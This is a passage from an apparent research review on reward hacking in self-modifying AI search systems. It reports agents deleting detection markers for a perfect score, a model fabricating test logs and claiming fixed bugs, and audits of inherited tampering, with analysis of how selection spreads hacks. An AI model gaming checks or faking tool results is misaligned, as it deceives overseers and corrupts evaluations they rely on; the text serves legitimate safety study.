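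The hacked and honest programs belonged to different lineages, and the honest lineage had kept the locked code intact by chance. So the case shows a hacked program outcompeting an honest one rather than a hack spreading into good code. OpenEvolve uses a version of MAP-Elites in which each cell keeps the higher-scoring program, and each island also drops its lowest scorers when it is full. Parent selection favours programs that are recent or score well. Poudel and colleagues write that the search did not retain the honest program, but they don't identify the step that removed it.

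They argue that the search had not moved away from FRC-style scoring, because the displacement came from a mutation outside the editable region. This explains the hack's origin, but selection put it in first place. An honest policy that must discard 83% of the tokens is very unlikely to outscore one that discards none, so the hack would probably have stayed in first place however long the run continued. With such a high score and 236 iterations left, it probably also became a parent. The paper doesn't report how many descendants it had or whether they kept the edit.

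Poudel and colleagues corrected the result by going back to the program from iteration 1073 and reporting it as the run's outcome. They acknowledge that this is a weak basis for a general claim. It is one program from one run, and two companion runs stalled before saving any results, so the good program may have come from a lucky lineage. FRC itself came from a different run, and the hack didn't affect it.

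They caught the problem because the score almost exactly matched that of a full cache. An edit that kept only slightly too many tokens would have looked like ordinary progress, since FRC scores about 91 when it discards 83% of the cache and 94 when it discards 75%.

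## What happened when the Darwin Gödel Machine was scored on hallucinated tool use?

Unlike the programs in the previous section, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can edit the system that produces their successors, because they edit their own code. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored the agents on not falsely claiming to have used tools, instead of on programming as usual. One variant got full marks with a reward hack that removed the evidence the score depended on.

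### The fault they wanted to fix

A language model cannot run a command itself, so it writes a request in a set format, the agent code runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. With very long prompts that included the records of all earlier tool use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote both the request and the result as ordinary text, and no tool ran. In one example, the task called for running some tests from Django, a Python web framework. Without running them, the model wrote a log in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds, explained why such a high speed was expected, and declared the bug fixed.

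A fake log can mislead the agent that wrote it. Sakana AI's blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that these logs became part of the model's context, and that the agent later proceeded as if its code changes had passed all the tests.

The faked logs came from the underlying model and were the fault that the new score was supposed to measure, not the reward hack. Agents that have never been through an evolutionary search have the same fault. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Gurram traced much of this to the agent code, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same response, then ended the run before the tool could start.

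The trigger seems to have been different in Zhang and colleagues' case, but Gurram's result suggests that changing an agent's code can reduce this kind of fabrication. So the problem was real, and the search could have solved it without gaming the score.

Faked tool use is also hard to catch by reading answers. Gurram's human graders, who saw only a description of each task and not the correct tool output, accepted eight answers in which the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. A reliable check needs a record of which tools ran.

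### How the score worked

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 iterations, compared with 80 in the main experiment. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, instead of the 10 to 200 used in the main experiment. They thought an agent that hallucinated on one task would probably do so on others.

Each task was worth up to 2 points. An agent earned up to 1 point for a log with no hallucinated tool use. It could earn the rest only if the log was clean, and that part depended on using tools in every call to the model. Without this second part, an agent that never used tools might get full marks. The agent's final score was its average over the three tasks.

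To detect hallucinations, Zhang and colleagues used special markers:

1. When a tool really runs, the agent code writes markers into the log to label the tool's name, its input and its result.
2. A checking function searches the model's plain text for those markers.
3. Only the agent code should write markers, so finding one in the model's text means that the model has imitated a record of tool use.

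This method works because the model's fake records tended to copy the format of the real ones in its prompt. The invented Django log has the labels "Tool Used", "Tool Input", "Tool Result" and "Tool Response", which correspond to the names of the four markers in the agent code. The method would miss a case where the model simply wrote that it had run the tests and they had passed, because there would be no marker to find.

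Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification and told them not to change the markers. But every agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers, because it was part of the agent code. The evaluator therefore relied on evidence from the agents that only an instruction protected.

### The two highest scorers

The search produced two variants that Zhang and colleagues describe as promising. They refer to them by their numbers in the archive's tree.

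| | Node 96 | Node 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 2 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| What the edits did | Improved the logging of tool use, then tried ways to stop hallucinations | Stopped writing the markers |
| Zhang and colleagues' verdict | A partial solution, with no hack | A hack that left the problem unsolved |

Node 96's score amounts to 5 of 6 possible points over the three tasks. Its ancestors first improved the logging so that the agent could tell more reliably when a tool call was fake. Later edits tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the model's text whenever the agent code determined that no tool had run.

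That remedy is closer to a hack than the verdict suggests, because the model still invents tool use, and deleting the invented text also deletes the marker that would have lowered the score. But a fake log does harm when the agent later relies on it. Deleting the log prevents this as long as the model's later prompts contain the cleaned text, whereas removing only the markers leaves every fake log in place. Three tasks are too few to say much about how often node 96 still failed.

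Node 114 reached its perfect score after only two modifications. The second changed the function that handles conversations with Claude. Before the edit, the function ran the requested tool and then logged the tool's name, input and result as three separate entries, each labelled with a marker. After the edit, it ran the tool in the same way but logged all three in a single entry called "tool_invocation", without the markers. The edit also removed the marker for the model's response to the tool's result.

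The log kept all the information about which tools had run. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which is a reasonable change to make. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved it.

Zhang and colleagues say that the edit bypassed their detection function but don't explain in detail how. The model's prompt probably no longer contained any markers for it to copy. It could still invent a test run, perhaps in the new format, and the function would find no markers. The function counted text without markers as free of hallucination, but the markers could also be missing because they no longer existed.

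It is less clear how node 114 earned the points for using tools. If the scoring code had counted markers to confirm that tools ran, removing the markers should have lowered the score. Either this part of the score used other evidence, or it also gave full marks when there was nothing to check.

By the definitions used here, the edit is a reward hack because it raised the score without fixing the fault, and it is tampering because it corrupted the evidence used for scoring. It is unclear whether the model meant to defeat the check. The model couldn't see the checking function, but the instruction about the markers had indicated that they mattered. It may have been gaming the score, or it may have ignored the instruction while tidying up the log, but the search would reward the edit either way.

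A more direct test would be to put the markers back into node 114 and score it again. Zhang and colleagues report that node 114 had not solved the problem, but they don't give that score, so we don't know how often it still hallucinated or whether its first modification had helped.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the case to illustrate a theoretical result that when a score doesn't reflect the real goal, a more effective search can raise the score faster without producing the desired behaviour. Node 114 is a good example of a score rising without the desired behaviour. It is weaker evidence that a more effective search raises the score faster, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare searches of different strengths.

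### Hidden checks and private tests

Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Node 114 shows that hiding the functions was not enough to prevent it. An agent can defeat a check without understanding it, because the search favours any edit that happens to do so. Node 114 was probably not the only such variant, since Sakana AI writes that the markers were removed "in some cases".

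In the main experiment, agents could have cheated in a different way, because the model that proposed their improvements saw SWE-bench's private tests. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to propose general improvements that were not specific to any one repository. They inspected the results by hand and found no memorised answers.

They also point to tests on other models and benchmarks. When they replaced the model in the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because answers stored in the agent code would work with any model. The Polyglot result is better evidence, because stored SWE-bench answers could not have helped there. The agent had evolved only on SWE-bench, yet it solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the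 first agent.

The two experiments also differed in what they scored. On SWE-bench, an agent submits a change to someone else's program and the benchmark's tests check whether it works, so the agent can't raise its score by rewriting its own logging code. In the hallucination experiment, the score was based on the logs, so a small edit to the logging code was enough to raise it. The lack of memorised answers in the main experiment is therefore little reason to trust a score based on logs that the agents write.

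### Which safeguard caught it?

The experiments had several safeguards. Agents ran in isolated sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and could not modify the host computer. Zhang and colleagues monitored scores and code changes, did not use any of the resulting agents in real development work, and kept the archive so they could investigate problems or return to earlier versions. They also warn users that the released code runs untrusted programs written by a model, which could behave destructively even without malicious intent.

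Most of these measures protect the computer from the agent. They were irrelevant to node 114, which changed only its own code, as every agent was supposed to do. A review of the code changes exposed the hack. Sakana AI credits the archive, arguing that a traceable lineage of every change let the researchers catch the behaviour quickly.

Node 114 could change what went into its logs but not what was in the archive. Researchers could therefore still compare the code from before and after the modification, even though the log no longer contained the markers. If the system had kept only the latest agent's code and score, they would have had a perfect score and no easy way to find out how the agent had achieved it.

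But a record of changes is only useful if someone reads it and understands what a change does. That was easier here because node 114 had the highest possible score, which gave the reviewers an obvious reason to look at it, and was only two modifications away from the first agent. The reviewers had also designed the markers, so they knew what removing them would do. A hack that slightly raised a middling score, twenty modifications into a lineage, would attract much less attention.

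Zhang and colleagues report finding no harmful or malicious behaviour, and say the modifications focused mainly on improving coding ability. A later automated audit by Wang and colleagues gives some reason for caution. It flagged many edits in the main experiments as tampering, and 30% of the flagged edits were in code that records results. Node 114's edit was in the same kind of code.

Sakana AI concedes that more work is needed to stop models from attempting such cheats. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the system a part that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. In this experiment, such a part could have kept its own record of which tools ran.

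### Did other variants inherit the edit?

The paper includes a tree of the variants from this run, coloured by score, with lines from parents to children. The text doesn't discuss any descendants of node 114, and the only code it includes from this run is the modification that produced node 114. Even a line from node 114 to a child would not prove that the child inherited the hack, because the child might have restored the markers.

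Zhang and colleagues have released the model output logs from the paper's experiments, which may make it possible to trace the edit further. Wang and colleagues' audit does not appear to settle the question, because it covered only the primary runs of each system, not side experiments such as comparisons with restricted versions.

The published account therefore proves that a reward hack entered the archive, and it includes the hack's code and a convincing explanation of why it was a hack. It does not show that any later variant inherited the hack. Node 114 may not have had any children, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule does not let agents with perfect scores become parents.

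## How does parent selection decide whether a hack has descendants?

An archive can store a hacked variant indefinitely, but the hack gets descendants only if the search picks that variant as a parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a short formula to set each variant's odds of being picked, so readers can calculate how much an inflated score raises those odds.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula

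Zhang and colleagues give each agent *i* a weight

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

where αᵢ is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents that score below 1. Agents with a perfect score have no chance. The search draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, and it can draw the same agent more than once.

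The first factor is an S-shaped function of the agent's score, steepest at 0.5 and nearly flat at low scores and close to 1. The second factor is the novelty bonus, which halves an agent's weight after its first working child and cuts it to a third of its original value after the second.

Suppose an archive holds twenty honest agents that each score 0.2, roughly where the SWE-bench run began, and none of them has children. Each has a selection weight of about 0.047, for a total of 0.949. Then add an agent that is no better than the others but has a hack that lifts its score to 0.5. Its weight is 0.5, so its chance of being selected on each draw is 0.5 / (0.949 + 0.5), or 34.5%, compared with 3.3% for each honest agent. The hacked agent becomes a parent at least once 57% of the time with two draws and 82% of the time with four.

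The next table gives the same calculation for other false scores.

| Recorded score of the hacked agent | Weight | Chance on each draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no inflation) | 0.047 | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.269 | 22.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 34.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.953 | 50.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.989 | 51.0% |
| 1.0 | Not eligible | 0% |

Fairly modest cheating brings most of the benefit. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the selection weight by more than ten, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 doesn't quite double the weight.

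Suppose the hacked agent has one working child, which inherits the hack and the score of 0.5. The parent's weight falls to 0.25, but the child adds a weight of 0.5, so each draw has a 44% chance of picking one of the two. If the child had lost the hack and its score had returned to 0.2, that chance would be only 24%.

The novelty bonus limits how often the search returns to the same hacked agent, but it doesn't stop the hack from spreading. Each child that inherits the hack adds 0.5 to the family's weight, while its parent loses at most 0.25. Once the family has three hacked agents, it gets more than half of the draws. But if a hacked agent's children all lose the hack, then after ten working children it weighs less than an honest agent with none.

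Unlike the agents in the example, the members of a real archive can't all be childless, because the archive grows from a single agent. Honest agents also improve, and once several of them score 0.5, a hack that yields 0.5 gives little advantage. The example also assumes that every child works, but only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. Failed children don't count towards nᵢ, so a hacked agent that mostly produces broken children keeps its full weight and the search continues to select it.

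### Why a perfect hack can't breed

The paper's main text says every agent keeps a non-zero chance of selection, but the appendix with the selection formula excludes agents with perfect scores. If the code follows the appendix, an agent whose hack earns it a perfect score cannot have children.

This exclusion is a poor safeguard. It would also stop an agent that solved every task legitimately from having children. And the parent of an agent whose hack earned a perfect score remains eligible, so it may produce another child with the same hack in a form that works on only some of the tasks.

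It is also unclear how the exclusion worked in the hallucination experiment, where scores ran from 0 to 2. Zhang and colleagues say only that all settings other than the number of tasks and the scoring function stayed the same. If the search used the raw scores, no agent scoring 1 or more could become a parent. That would rule out both node 114, which scored 2.0, and node 96, the best result without a hack, which scored 1.67. If the search halved the scores first, only perfect scorers like node 114 would have been ineligible, and node 96 would have had a weight of about 0.97 before its first child.

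### Tampering that rides along

Tampering can be passed on to descendants without raising the score. Each child in the Darwin Gödel Machine starts from its parent's code, and the search scores and selects whole agents, not individual edits. Suppose one modification adds a better tool for searching files and also stops the agent from logging its errors. If the tool raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4, the agent's weight rises from 0.047 to 0.269. The agent is then more likely to be selected as a parent, and its children start with the logging change even though it contributed nothing to the score. Geneticists use the term hitchhiking for a similar effect, in which a neutral or mildly harmful mutation spreads because it is near a useful one on the same chromosome.

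How long a neutral edit lasts along a line of descent depends on how often later edits overwrite it by chance. If that happens with probability *p* in each generation, the edit survives *g* generations with probability (1 − p)^g. If p is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, the edit has about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations and an even chance of lasting 13 or 14. The chance of lasting ten generations drops to 11% if p is 0.2, as it might be in a file that agents rewrite constantly, and rises to 90% if p is 0.01. The archive also keeps the older agents that still contain the edit, so the search can branch from them even after one line has lost it.

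A hack that raises the score should last longer, because a descendant that loses it is less likely to become a parent. Suppose the hacked agent from the first example has the same 5% chance of losing the hack in each generation, and its score drops from 0.5 to 0.2 when that happens. If each generation's parents come only from the newest descendants, in proportion to the first factor of the formula, the share of agents carrying the hack settles at about 94% instead of shrinking towards zero, because agents that have lost it are rarely selected as parents.

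Selection can work against tampering that damages an agent's performance, but only if the damage stands out from ordinary luck. An agent that solves 24 of 60 tasks has a weight of 0.269, and losing one task lowers it to 0.237. But an agent with a 40% chance of solving each task could easily solve 20 or 28 of them, which would give it a weight of 0.159 or 0.417. That much noise almost completely hides a tampering edit that loses one task in sixty.

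### Always the best, one per cell, or islands

Under a rule that always builds on the highest-scoring agent, the hacked agent in the example would be the only parent, unless an honest agent already scored 0.51. In that case, the hacked agent would have no children.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used this rule in AIDE², a system that improves a machine-learning research agent by always editing the version with the best grade so far. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven beat the current leader, and the top grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The other 92 rewrites had no children, so any tampering in them ended there unless the editing agent picked up the idea from reading earlier proposals. Tampering in an accepted rewrite would have passed to every later proposal until an edit removed it. The system accepted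 its first rewrite at step 2, so a harmful edit there could have affected all 97 later proposals. Always editing the best version gives tampering fewer ways into the surviving lineage, but leaves fewer clean branches in use if it gets in.

MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly at random from the occupied cells, regardless of score. With 21 occupied cells, a hacked candidate has a 4.8% chance of being the next parent, whether its recorded score is 0.5 or 0.95. The false score matters only when a child inherits the hack, lands in another cell and replaces the unhacked candidate there. The hack then occupies two cells, and the chance that the next parent carries it rises to 9.5%. The hack spreads more slowly at first than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but each cell it takes over removes an unhacked candidate from the archive.

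FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to evolve programs for mathematical problems, divides its programs among separate populations called islands. At intervals it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. This reset is meant to move effort away from stalled islands, and it also deletes any tampering that exists only in the islands it empties.

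By contrast, resets tend to spread a hack that gives the top score. If one of ten islands has such a hack, it is among the five that survive the first reset, and each of the five emptied islands has a 1 in 5 chance of restarting from the hack. On average one of them does, so the number of hacked islands doubles to two. If no honest program catches up, the number doubles again on average at the next reset, to four. Each reset also deletes the honest programs in the islands it empties. Separating the islands slows a hack's spread between resets, but a reset can copy the hack to other islands, along with any neutral tampering in the same program.

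### Crediting ancestors with their descendants' success

All of these rules judge an agent by its own score or not at all. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges it by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own score is a weak guide to what it will lead to, since a strong agent can have disappointing descendants and a mediocre one can found a productive line. Their estimate of an agent's promise adds up every test result in its clade:

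estimate(a) = passes in the clade of a / (passes + failures in the clade of a).

The search chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a probability distribution centred near that agent's estimate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when the agent's clade has few results, so agents with little evidence are sometimes chosen. It narrows as results accumulate and as the budget runs down.

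The search also separates making agents from testing them, so it can run one agent on one task and then decide what to do next. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. Under that rule, 800 tests allow about 55 agents, an average of about 15 tests each. Agents with better results of their own are more likely to get further tests.

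Wang, Piękos and colleagues used completed search trees to measure how well each system's ratings of agents correlated with the best score later found among each agent's descendants. They calculated their own estimate without the branch that contained this best score, so that the estimate couldn't simply include the answer. The table gives the correlations, and the weighted figures count a rating more if it rests on more tests.

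| Rating method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade estimate leads in every column, though most of its lead on SWE-bench depends on the weighting. With 800 tests for each system, it also led to a slightly better final agent, which solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and used less than half the computing time.

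But the estimate predicts recorded scores. If a lineage contained a hack, the descendants' scores would be inflated too, and the estimate would predict them very well. The reported gains don't seem to come from a hack, since the best agent from a larger run also beat its starting agent on unseen tasks, scoring 40.1% compared with 34.8%.

The effect of pooling on a hack depends on whether the agent's children inherit it. Suppose an agent can solve 12 of 60 tasks but records 30 passes by using a hack, and it has three children that each attempt 60 tasks.

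- If the children lose the hack and pass 12 tasks each, the clade has 66 passes in 240 tests, and the estimate falls to 0.275.
- If they inherit it and record 30 passes each, the clade has 120 passes in 240 tests, and the estimate stays at 0.5 with four times as much evidence behind it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine would give the hacked parent a weight of 0.125 whether or not its children inherit the hack, because its formula uses only the parent's score and the number of its working children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore reduces selection of a hacked parent much faster when the hack isn't inherited, but it is more exposed when the hack is inherited. It has no penalty for having many children, and it tends to test high scorers, so hacked agents get more tests, each of which can add another false pass to the clade's total.

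Pooling also raises the estimates of ancestors that don't have the hack. If the hacked agent's parent passed 12 of 60 tasks, the parent's estimate would be 0.26 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. The search would then return to that parent more often. This could help, since new branches from the parent start without the hack. Or the parent's code may have made the hack easy to find, in which case the search will probably find it again.

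### Lucky scores and false scores

An agent can hold an undeserved place in an archive without any hack if it gets a lucky score. Researchers who use MAP-Elites for robots have studied this closely, because a simulated robot often performs differently each time it runs. The basic algorithm tests each candidate only once, so a lucky candidate keeps its cell until another beats its score. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) points out that the lucky candidate may be keeping out a better one.

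In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) measured the damage on four simulated tasks, one with a robot arm and three with walking robots. They ran each method ten times, then tested every candidate in the final collections another 512 times to measure its quality. On one of the walking tasks, MAP-Elites ended up with a worse collection than a method that generated candidates at random and put them in the same kind of grid. They attribute this to MAP-Elites repeatedly producing and testing near-copies of its existing candidates, which gives it many chances at a lucky result.

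Luck can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, evolved controllers for drone swarms and got a grid with 2,937 occupied cells from single tests. After they retested every controller 100 times and sorted the controllers again by average behaviour, only 700 cells were occupied. The performance score had no noise because it was calculated directly from the controller's settings, so the lost cells reflect unreliable behaviour measurements rather than inflated scores. Such measurements can still make an archive that sorts by behaviour look much more varied than it is.

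The obvious remedy is to test more. Engebraaten and colleagues found that averaging five tests per controller during the search produced a smaller but more accurate grid, with 37.0% surviving the retest, up from 23.8%. Ten tests raised this only to 40.4%. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), by Justesen and colleagues, describes a method that uses tests more efficiently. A newcomer takes a cell only if it is still ahead after as many tests as the occupant has had. Each time a newcomer falls short, the occupant is tested again, so a lucky score gradually falls to its true level.

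Flageat and Cully found that testing every new candidate heavily before admitting it made the archive less varied on two of the walking tasks. They think this is probably because strict testing keeps out stepping stones, early candidates that are unreliable but useful as parents. On the hardest task, it worked much better to admit candidates after one test, retest the whole archive in every generation, and keep a few reserves in each cell in case the current solution turned out to be overrated.

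The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on 10 SWE-bench tasks, then tests those that can edit code on another 50. It tests an agent on 140 more only if the agent scores above 40% and ranks in the archive's top two, so the extra testing goes where a lucky score would do the most harm. An agent that stops after the second stage keeps its score from 60 tasks for the rest of the run.

None of this helps much against a hack. A recorded score has three parts:

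recorded score = real ability + inflation from the hack + luck.

Averaging *m* independent tests divides the typical size of the luck by √m, so 16 tests cut it to a quarter, but the inflation from a hack that works every time stays the same. For example, an honest agent that can solve 40% of tasks might score 0.47 by luck, while a hacked agent that can solve 20% always scores 0.5. The Darwin Gödel Machine would at first give the hacked agent about 1.2 times the honest agent's selection weight. After enough repeats, the honest agent's average score settles at its true rate of 0.4, the hacked agent's stays at 0.5, and the ratio of their weights rises to nearly 1.9.

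Methods that reward consistency could make this worse. Flageat and Cully treat it as an advantage when an algorithm keeps candidates that behave the same way on every test, which makes sense for robots that need to stay upright. But a program that overwrites its accuracy with a fixed number is also perfectly consistent. Repeated testing does lower the score of a hack that works only some of the time, but only to its average, so a hack that works half the time still inflates the score by half as much.

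Children's scores can help show whether an agent scored high through luck or through a hack in its code. Luck doesn't pass from parent to child, so a lucky agent's children should tend to score close to its real ability. A hack usually does pass on, which keeps the children's scores high. If most of the children score well below their parent, the parent may have been lucky, or it may have had a hack that they lost. If they score just as well, the scores alone can't separate a real improvement from an inherited hack. Separating them requires new tasks if the hack is a store of memorised answers, or a different way of recording results if it is in the logging code.

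## How much tampering do audits find in the lineages of the best agents?

Reading the code sometimes distinguishes an inherited hack from a real improvement, which scores alone can't do. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the code changes from the published runs of five systems and flag edits that looked like tampering. In three of the systems, it flagged something in most iterations, and the best agents at the end of the longest runs still carried several flagged edits. The strength of this evidence depends on what counted as tampering, how often the model was wrong, and whether the edits affected the scores.

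### Five roles and seven obligations

Wang and colleagues label each case in two ways. The first label, the functional role, identifies the operation that went wrong:

- **Execution** configures, loads or runs a variant.
- **Evaluation** turns what the variant did into measurements, scores or judgments.
- **Selection** uses results to accept, reject, keep or promote variants.
- **Recording** creates or updates records of versions, results and decisions.
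- **Propagation** supplies variants, records or memory to a later iteration.

The role depends on what the code does, not on when it runs or which component contains it. The second label, the obligation, is a condition that should hold but no longer does.

| Obligation | What should be true | Hypothetical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Reporting the share of tasks that ran without crashing as the share solved |
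| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Logging a failed run as completed |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the procedure that governs it | Skipping a required second round of tests |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reading the answers to held-out tasks |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected objects keep their contents and identity | Editing the file of expected outputs |
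| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the right variant, run and version attached | Presenting an old variant's saved result as a new one's |
| Required-set completeness | Everything required is present when it is needed | Averaging only the tasks that finished in time |

An edit that replaces a program's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it gets the labels "recording" and "representational fidelity". The program has already computed the accuracy correctly, but the saved value no longer matches it.

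Other cases are harder to label. In the hallucination experiment, node 114 stopped writing the markers that the checking function looked for. This is a recording problem, but the obligation it violated could be completeness, because required markers were missing, or procedural integrity, because the agent was told not to change them.

In one passage, Wang and colleagues describe tampering as taking shortcuts that raise measured performance without raising real ability. But their labelling rules don't require a higher score, so their counts of tampering are not counts of reward hacks.

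### Testing the auditors with planted edits

Wang and colleagues couldn't measure an auditor's accuracy on the real runs because nobody had verified which edits in them were tampering. Instead, they planted edits of known types, much as software engineers plant bugs to test whether their tools find them.

1. They took recorded code changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, from its successor HyperAgents and from AFlow, along with the earlier version of every file that each change touched.
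2. They had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol write one to five pairs of edits for each change. One edit in a pair tampers, while the other is benign, belongs in the same place and has the same apparent purpose. The model's prompt included real examples of tampering that people had found by hand in the runs.
3. They inserted the planted edits into the full change and gave it to an auditor with the original files.
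4. In the classification test, they told the auditor which lines to judge. In the localisation test, the auditor had to find the tampering itself.

The same model wrote both edits in each pair, so an auditor could not succeed just by recognising the model's style. The test sets had 1,765 examples for classification and 1,801 for localisation. The table gives the main results and the cost of each localisation test at public prices.

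| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Planted tampering located | Planted benign edits flagged | Localisation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
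| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | n/a |

Judging a given set of lines was much easier than finding the right lines in a large change. After training on 1,000 localisation examples, the small Qwen model located nearly as much tampering as Claude Opus 5, but it also flagged 81.2% of the benign edits. The share of tampering located therefore isn't enough to rate an auditor.

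Wang and colleagues chose GPT 5.6 Luna to audit the real runs because it did almost as well as the best models at about 3% of Sol's cost. Luna was better at locating tampering than at explaining what was wrong. It located about three-quarters of the planted edits. It both located the tampering and named the right role for 40.2% of the planted edits, or a little over half of those it found, and both located the tampering and named the right obligation for 46.0%.

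Luna comes from the same family as Sol, which wrote the planted edits, so it may be better at detecting the kinds of tampering Sol would write than other kinds. Claude Opus 5, which is from a different family, got the highest classification accuracy, so models other than OpenAI's can also detect the planted edits.

### How often Luna flagged real changes

The systems that Wang and colleagues audited differ widely in what they can edit. ADAS uses a fixed agent to write new agents. AFlow searches for better workflows, which are programs that arrange model calls and other steps. HyperAgents lets agents rewrite their own code, including the procedure that proposes improvements. ScientistOne, an automated research system, doesn't evolve its own agent code, but its agents modify the files and settings of their tasks, so Wang and colleagues included it as a boundary case.

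The next table gives the results. Dividing each total by the average per iteration gives the approximate number of iterations in the last column.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Iterations audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | About 130 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | About 450 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | About 140 |
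| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | About 55 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | About 115 |

ADAS has the highest rate, although the agent that writes its variants never changes. So frequent findings don't require agents that rewrite their own ability to edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fewer flagged iterations than ADAS or HyperAgents, but it averages nearly two findings per flagged iteration.

These rates are a poor guide to which design is safest because Wang and colleagues count findings per iteration, not per edit or per line. A change that touches many files gives an auditor more to flag than a small change to a workflow. AFlow's rate may be low because its search allows little tampering, or because its changes are short.

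The types of finding also varied between systems. Execution problems were the most common type in ADAS, at 42%, and 48% of AFlow's findings concerned provenance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 27% involved records that didn't match what they represented and 22% involved something missing. Luna often assigned the wrong type to planted edits, and some percentages rest on few cases, such as AFlow's 48%, which is about ten findings.

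### What the final agents carried

Wang and colleagues used each system's own criterion to identify the best agent at each iteration, then counted the findings from its lineage that were still active. The final best agents averaged 5.2 active findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In the first two systems, some findings from before iteration 10 were still active when the runs ended after 80 to 100 iterations.

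The audit provides the most direct evidence so far that tampering can be inherited in an archive of self-modifying agents. It traces its findings down to the best agents the searches produced, which the published account of node 114 does not do.

A flagged edit that lasts 80 iterations may have survived far fewer than 80 modifications, because only changes along its own lineage can remove it. If an agent created at iteration 8 next becomes a parent at iteration 60, its code stays unchanged in the archive for the 52 iterations in between. Wang and colleagues don't report how many modifications separate the first agent from the final one.

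Early edits would also tend to last even if they were harmless. When an archive holds only a few agents, each one has a good chance of being an ancestor of the eventual winner, so many ordinary improvements from the first ten iterations should be in the final agent too. It would be useful to compare how long flagged and unflagged edits to the same files lasted. If the flagged edits lasted no longer, the archive would have no special tendency to preserve tampering.

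The averages also suggest that lineages don't simply accumulate findings. At 1.18 findings per iteration, an agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine would reach its 3.5 findings after three typical modifications. HyperAgents would need between five and six to reach 5.2. If the winning lineages were longer than this, either later edits removed some of the findings, which would mean that tampering often disappears without anyone looking for it, or these lineages picked up fewer than usual, which would mean that the best agents come from lineages with less tampering. The published averages don't show which happened.

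Both averages come from a small number of final agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's average of 3.5 probably comes from two, because about 140 iterations is a little less than two of its 80-iteration runs. The HyperAgents average probably comes from five. One unusual run could have changed either average a lot.

Wang and colleagues don't explain in the main paper how they decided that a finding was still active. This matters because lines that remain in the code may no longer run, or a later edit elsewhere may have cancelled their effect.

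### How many of the findings were mistakes?

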